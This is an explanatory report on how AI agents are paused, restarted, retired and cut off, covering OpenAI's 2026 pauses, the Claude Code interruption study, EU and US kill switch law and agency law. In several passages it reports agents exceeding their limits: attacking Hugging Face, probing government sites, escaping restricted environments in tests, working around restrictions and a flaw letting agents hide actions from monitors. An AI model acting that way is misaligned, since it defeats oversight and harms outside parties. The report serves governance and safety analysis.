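| Accept work as finished | The work remains unaccepted, and the request goes to the owner's manager after five working days. |
| Renew access | The access ends on its expiry date. |
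| Pause | The agent pauses when the deadline for answering a serious alert passes. |
| Restart | The agent stays paused. |
| Retire | The operations team suspends the agent on its review date and keeps its configuration. |
| Delete | The records stay until their retention period ends. |

These defaults reduce what the agent can do and preserve what people might need later. They do not suit a service that people cannot safely go without. For such a service, the default should be to switch to a substitute prepared in advance, such as staff who do the work by hand, and the agent should keep its access until the substitute has taken over.

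OpenAI applies the same default to its own research, pausing when it is uncertain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

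The same choice arises if the stopping mechanism itself fails. OpenAI's Control Room checks whether each research job still has permission to use a model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a researcher or a monitoring system can order it to end a job. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, if Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it recovers. An outage therefore interrupts work that uses those models, but an attacker can't keep an agent running by disabling Control Room.

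Microsoft offers a slower schedule for agents that nobody uses. Under a preview policy that administrators have to turn on, *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports, the service notifies owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. That gives people a year after the agent is disabled to notice that it is missing. A tax agent that works for two weeks each April would be idle for about 351 days. The policy would disable it in July but not delete it before the next April, when someone would have to re-enable it for it to work. If it missed that season, the service would delete it that summer.

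### How people interrupt Claude Code

Evidence on how people use the power to stop an agent comes mainly from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed sessions of Claude Code. Users who had completed about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Users also let Claude act without individual approval in over 40 percent of sessions by their 750th session, compared with about 20 percent among newer users.

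Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and Claude Code asks new users for approval by default.

The researchers also used Claude to sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The most common ones were:

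| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
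| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This supports letting an agent pause itself, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments. A count of stops also leaves out the times Claude should have stopped but carried on.

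Few of these interruptions were emergencies. A programmer who stops Claude to correct a misunderstanding can let it continue a minute later, and requiring a second person's approval would only be a nuisance. The stricter restart rule is for pauses that someone ordered because they suspected harm.

The percentages are also weak evidence about agents that work unattended. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user was often still watching. Anthropic has less detailed data on other agents built with its models, but only 0.8 percent of their actions appeared irreversible. The invoice agent makes payments and sends emails all day with nobody watching, so the retailer can't assume that a person would interrupt it in time.

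Anthropic concludes that rules should ensure that people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter approval rules. The study did not compare the number of accidents under the two arrangements.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own models and agents several times in 2026. Most of these pauses affected research and training, not agents at work for customers, but the company faced the same question of when to restart:

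| What OpenAI paused | Condition for restarting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | A review of whether each kind of work could safely resume | Some work resumed under new controls, and some remained paused in August. |
| Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Training resumed after two weeks. |
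| Its largest planned run of such training | Evidence of alignment and new safety and security requirements | OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models, in September | Confidence that it had additional safeguards | Both resumed on 1 October. |

The August restart date comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Both that account and the one from August attribute the decisions to "we", without naming the person or committee that made them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the people who approved a restart were also responsible for finishing the models.

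OpenAI said it would resume training after its September pause "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also said it expected to pause again as AI develops. Its restart condition has the same weakness as "clear the invoice backlog", because nobody outside the company can check whether OpenAI is confident. A restart condition should be as specific as a finishing condition. For the invoice agent, it could require that the operations team has found the cause, the agent handles the original faulty case correctly, and the accounts manager and a named security officer have both approved the restart.

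Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of its agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

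The accounts differ on when the pause began. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, but Condon reports that OpenAI decided to halt development within hours of a disclosure on Friday, 25 September. OpenAI may have stopped some work first and widened the pause later. An organization should record the time and scope of every pause so that it can answer such questions later.

The evidence from outside OpenAI is incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but by 22 October they had not verified the fixes. Like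 the accounts manager with a bonus, OpenAI was deciding whether to restart training in which it had a commercial interest.

OpenAI lets users decide whether to restart individual tasks. In July, it described a model for long tasks that often kept trying when it met a restriction, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its restricted environment. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and later restored it with new controls. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when a monitor pauses a session under these controls, the user can review the case and decide whether the model should continue. OpenAI planned a similar arrangement for Astra in ChatGPT and Codex. When another company's software calls Astra directly, the task stops instead of pausing for the user's review.

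This rule is looser than the one in the decision table. It works if users read the warning, but a user who wants the result has a reason to click "continue". The retailer could let users resume a paused session that only reads invoices, but require the owner's approval if the agent was about to make a payment.

By late November, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), drawing on interviews by Axios, reports that people at the two companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until they can be reliably controlled, but this did not commit the company to stopping. OpenAI had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra for more time to meet its safety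 criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic had delayed a stage of training and paused some tests that gave its models internet access.

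## What suppliers, regulators and the law can decide

The retailer can decide who may pause or retire the invoice agent, but it doesn't control everything the agent needs. Outsiders can also end or change the agent, and some may not know that the retailer uses one.

| Outsider | What it can end | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The model, or one customer's access to it | The agent's instructions, notes and credentials, which may work with another model |
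| The platform that hosts the agent | Its runs, schedules and stored memory | Tokens that other companies issued, and payments the bank has accepted |
| A service the agent depends on, such as the bank | One kind of action | The agent, which carries on with its other work |
| A public authority | Whatever the law lets it order, usually through a supplier | Effects that other systems have already accepted |

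### OpenAI's division of duties in 2023

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) is an early account of who should be able to stop an agent. It distinguishes between the model developer, who trains the model, the system deployer, who builds and runs the agent around it, and the user, who gives the agent a goal. One company can hold several roles. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI develops the model and runs part of the infrastructure, so it shares the deployer's role with the company that builds the app.

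They suggest that deployers could be required to let users shut an agent down gracefully at any time. Users should be able to stop one category of action, such as payments, or the whole agent and any helpers it has started. The agent should also prepare for being stopped halfway through a task. If it has invited two of five people to a meeting, a script it set up earlier could send those two a message that the meeting may not happen.

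If the user can't or won't stop a harmful agent, Shavit and colleagues suggest that the deployer or the operator of the computers it runs on could do so. Either could bear some responsibility for harm they could have prevented by stopping the agent. But both would need to know roughly what their customers' agents are doing, which threatens privacy, and they could misuse their power by policing harmless work. The paper leaves open how to limit that power.

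The developer is now often a deployer too. Anthropic hosts customers' agents as well as developing the models, and OpenAI's monitors can pause a session in its own products. Shavit and colleagues discussed outside shutdowns mainly as a response to harm, but customers now also face them for commercial reasons, when a supplier changes its products or has a dispute with another company.

### Withdrawing a model is not retiring an agent

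A supplier that withdraws a model stops offering it in one or more products. If nobody chooses a replacement model for the invoice agent, the harness may still start a run every morning. Each run would fail immediately, but the payment token would still work. The retailer can also retire its agent while thousands of other customers keep using the same model.

A supplier can withdraw a model from one product and keep it in another. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available through the API, which lets other companies' software call the model. In October, OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from Codex and kept it in the API. Programmers who used it in Codex had to switch, but companies whose software called it through the API could continue. The retailer should therefore check which product a withdrawal notice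 covers before changing anything.

Published shutdown dates are not always reliable. Vaughan (2026), in *The GPT-5.3-Codex Countdown*, reports that GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT's list of models on 12 June without advance notice, although OpenAI's page gave 10 August as the shutdown date. OpenAI moved existing conversations to versions of GPT-5.5. This is one blogger's account, but it illustrates how a change of model could go unnoticed. An agent fails visibly if the supplier blocks its old model, but if the supplier substitutes a new one, the agent keeps working under the same name and credentials and may match invoices differently from one day to the next.

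Some suppliers give customers time to switch models. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps selected older models available for a limited period while an organization moves its work.

A supplier may also keep a model after withdrawing it. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it expresses about future models. With the weights preserved, Anthropic could run an old model again, but the commitment gives customers no right to do so. A lender that has to explain a two-year-old loan refusal therefore still depends on its own records.

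### What to test before changing models

Vaughan advises Codex users to check their configurations and recalculate their costs before a model disappears. An agent that makes payments needs more than that. The retailer could go through these steps while the old model is still available for comparison:

1. **Find every use of the old model.** The second agent, the evaluator and any emergency fallback may depend on it too.
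2. **Replay old cases.** The new model processes past invoices with payments and email switched off, including those that went wrong before. Someone compares its results with the correct ones.
3. **Check how it finishes.** The retailer compares the new model's completion claims with the accounting system, since it may stop earlier or carry on longer than the old one.
4. **Check what it does when refused.** A tester lets the payment token expire mid-task and sees whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a way around it.
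5. **Repeat the stand-down drill.** The harness may be the same, but the new model could delegate more work or start longer commands.
6. **Change the evaluator separately.** If the retailer replaces both models on the same day, it can't tell whether a change in the acceptance rate comes from better work or a more lenient judge.

A test with no errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If the new model handles 200 representative past invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, because at that rate it would have about a 5 percent chance of making no errors (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 40 invoices a day, that rate would mean three errors in a five-day week. Ruling out a rate above 0.5 percent with the same confidence takes about 600 invoices without an error.

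The notice period limits how many cases the retailer can collect. Vaughan wrote on 15 June that the API would block new requests to three older models on 30 June. That left about 11 working days, in which the retailer would receive only 440 new invoices. The retailer therefore needs a set of test cases ready before any notice arrives, and it should start the new model with low payment limits.

### When a supplier cuts off a customer

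A supplier can also keep a model and stop selling it to a particular company. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the last day. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, but would not supply new models in the meantime.

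OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the product, widens access to Astra and strengthens the rules on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, and Clubic notes that OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

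Developers who used Cursor had 76 days' notice of an event that they could not prevent or be sure would happen. They were not parties to the contract, and the dispute had nothing to do with their conduct. Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it restricted the programming company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, though OpenAI never completed the purchase.

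The law offers such customers little help. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who decide to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them. An organization that buys an agent from an intermediary should therefore ask how much notice the model's developer must give, whether a sale of the intermediary would shorten that notice, and how quickly the intermediary must pass the notice on. It can also keep a second supplier's model tested and ready. If an outage would do little harm, a manual procedure may be cheaper.

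### The EU's duties to stop, correct and suspend

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties to halt an AI system, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or help select job applicants. These duties would normally apply to the lender's loan agent, but probably not to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

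| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name | The people who oversee the system must be able to intervene or interrupt it, with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. |
| 20 | The provider | If it has reason to think the system breaks the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform those it supplied. |
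| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system in its work | It must give oversight to competent people with the authority to act. If normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. |

In the Act, "withdrawing" a system means only preventing further supply, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Recalling a system means taking it back from deployers or disabling it there. A provider could therefore withdraw a faulty loan agent that keeps running at 30 lenders until the provider recalls it or the lenders suspend it.

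If the lender, as deployer, notices that the agent may be discriminating against some applicants, it has to suspend the agent without waiting for the provider or an official. National authorities can also order a correction, withdrawal or recall. Article 14 requires a means of interrupting a system, but that doesn't guarantee the stop will take effect in every connected system.

The division is less clear when a lender buys access to a general model and builds its own loan agent. The lender becomes both provider and deployer when it uses that agent under its own name, so all three articles bind it. The model's developer has separate duties, and these articles do not require it to keep the model available.

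None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until then, the lender's duty to suspend a harmful agent has to come from other law, its contracts or its own rules.

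### The US kill switch bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the suppliers of the largest AI systems control of the kill switch and let the government order them to use it. It would cover a system if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

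Each company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. An order would work as follows:

1. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, the Secretary concludes that a covered incident has taken place and orders a proportionate response.
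2. The company carries out the order and preserves the model's weights and operating records. As far as practicable, it tells operators and users how the order might affect them.
3. The company confirms that it has complied, and the Secretary verifies this by audit, inspection or similar means.
4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

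Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. Only the company can appeal, so a hospital or retailer that depends on the model would receive a notice at best.

Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The first three count even if they cause no damage. But the definition excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, and the test arguably stopped meeting that requirement when the agents reached the internet, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". A company could therefore dispute whether the bill covers the incident that its sponsors cite.

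In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The case for this authority is strongest where a company's commercial interest conflicts with a shutdown, or where the harm falls on people who aren't its customers. The bill would also require a stopping mechanism to be in place before an emergency. Otherwise, a company might discover during the emergency that it has none. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* counts the inability to shut down a model reliably as a loss of control.

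The main practical objection to an ordered shutdown is that many services may depend on one model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and its milder steps could reduce the damage, but it doesn't require anyone to have a working backup. An organization that can't tolerate an interruption would have to prepare its own backup.

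People also disagree about who should hold the switch. IT Brew asks whether it should be the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that makes agents visible to their owners, thinks a universal switch is nearly impossible and compares it to shutting down the internet worldwide. He recommends that organizations control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's. His objection is weaker when one company hosts the model, because under the bill that company would have to stop only its own service. Models with public weights are harder to stop because the developer can't halt copies on other people's computers, so his objection is stronger there.

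In a letter to lawmakers that Goryachev quotes, OpenAI describes an end goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software could react faster than a government department, but Goryachev points out that OpenAI would then set the conditions for shutting down its own system. Government shutdown orders and automatic shutdowns could work together if an outside body checked those conditions.

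The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It was still pending in early September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*. IT Brew reports that a Senate bill announced that month also proposes an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems. As with the House bill, the argument for it is that agents have already escaped their boundaries and somebody needs a quick way to stop them. The objections are also similar, since a button can interrupt the same services and somebody has to decide who may press it.

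Courts may decide these questions before Congress does. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

### How an agent's authority ends in law

For centuries, the common law of agency has dealt with people who act on behalf of others. A principal authorizes an agent, such as a buyer or a broker, to make commitments in the principal's name. This actual authority can end when the task is complete, when an agreed period runs out, or when the principal revokes it, dies or loses mental capacity.

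Outsiders may still be able to rely on the agent afterwards. If the principal's conduct led them to believe that the agent had authority, the agent has apparent, or ostensible, authority until that belief is no longer reasonable. Blycha and colleagues cite the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A man had let a trader understand that his wife could buy on his behalf, and then became insane, which ended her actual authority. She kept ordering from the trader, who didn't know about the insanity, and the court held that the husband had to pay.

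The invoice agent could create the same problem. For months, it has settled small disputes over freight charges with suppliers by email. If the retailer revokes the agent's authority at 10:00, a message already queued could still go out at 10:20 and accept a supplier's extra charge of $600. A supplier that has not been told of the change has a good argument that the retailer must pay. Suppliers cannot see that the agent's tokens have been revoked, so the retailer also has to notify them, starting with those that have open queries.

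### Whether software can be an agent in this sense

Whether these rules apply to software is disputed. An AI system is not a legal person. It can't consent to act for someone, owe them a duty or pay damages, all of which the law expects of a human agent. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

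Courts can decide a case without settling the question. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court let a claim proceed on the theory that a supplier of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent, but the alleged agent was the company, not its program.

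Whether the law treats the software like a human agent or as a tool matters most when the software exceeds its instructions. If the invoice agent is like a human agent, the retailer could argue that the agent had no authority to accept the $600 charge and that the supplier should have realized this. If it is only a tool, the email is the retailer's own message, and an internal limit that the supplier never saw is a weaker defense. After a revocation, both views often lead to the same practical advice, because the supplier's position depends heavily on what it knew. Countries may differ on which view applies, but the retailer can make this matter less by writing the rules into its contracts.

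### Ending authority by contract

Blycha and colleagues propose writing such rules into contracts that software can apply. Each agent would appear in an official register, linked to a person or company that is responsible for it. One document would define what the agent may do and when its owner can suspend or decommission it. A second document, between two companies, would cover dealings between their agents, including what triggers revocation, how long a party has to remedy a fault and who bears the loss. A program outside the model would check each action against these terms.

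When a trigger occurs and any remedy period has passed, a central system would revoke the agent's authority and every credential derived from it. It would also notify the programs that protect the other companies, and those programs would then refuse the agent. The records would show when the authority legally ended and when the agent actually stopped, so a court could see what happened in between. If a full stop would cause serious loss, the contract could narrow the agent's authority instead.

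Suppose the retailer and a large supplier agree on these steps for the invoice agent:

| Trigger | What happens to the agent's authority | Time to remedy the fault first |
|---|---|---|
| Three disputed freight charges in a month | It may propose settlements, but a clerk must confirm them. | Ten working days |
| The disputes continue for another month | It may only answer questions. | Five working days |
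| It sends false bank details, or either side suspects an attack | All its authority ends. | None |

The arrangement works well for ordinary errors because deliveries continue while the retailer repairs the agent, and neither side has to argue about whether three mistakes justify ending the relationship. A remedy period can't apply to the case in the last row, where ten working days would give an attacker two weeks. The contract therefore has to let either side suspend the agent at once and discuss the cause later.

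Under the proposal, if a revocation message is lost, a company that hasn't heard of the revocation can rely on the credential until it expires. If credentials last 30 minutes and the agent commits the retailer to $500 every 12 minutes, about $1,250 in commitments could go through after the revocation. Credentials that expire sooner reduce this amount, and the contract can state who bears it. The contract can also say that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the system records it, which makes it harder for the supplier to claim that it reasonably relied on the agent.

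The contract can't bind a supplier that never signed it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that legislators would have to decide whether an entry in the register counts as notice to everyone else. If a retailer has hundreds of small suppliers, most of them probably have no software to receive a revocation. The design also can't recall a copy of an agent running on somebody else's computer, though companies in the system could refuse to deal with it.

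The proposal is untested. Its authors have not finished specifying the protocol, and they list validation and a detailed threat model among the open questions. They also invite governments and companies to discuss it with them commercially, so they have an interest in its adoption. The retailer can get much of the legal benefit without a register by adding a clause to its ordinary purchase terms. The clause would name an email address for notices, make a revocation effective once the notice arrives there, and require a person to confirm any commitment above a set amount. A supplier that accepts those terms would find it hard to argue later that it relied on the agent having more authority than they allow.
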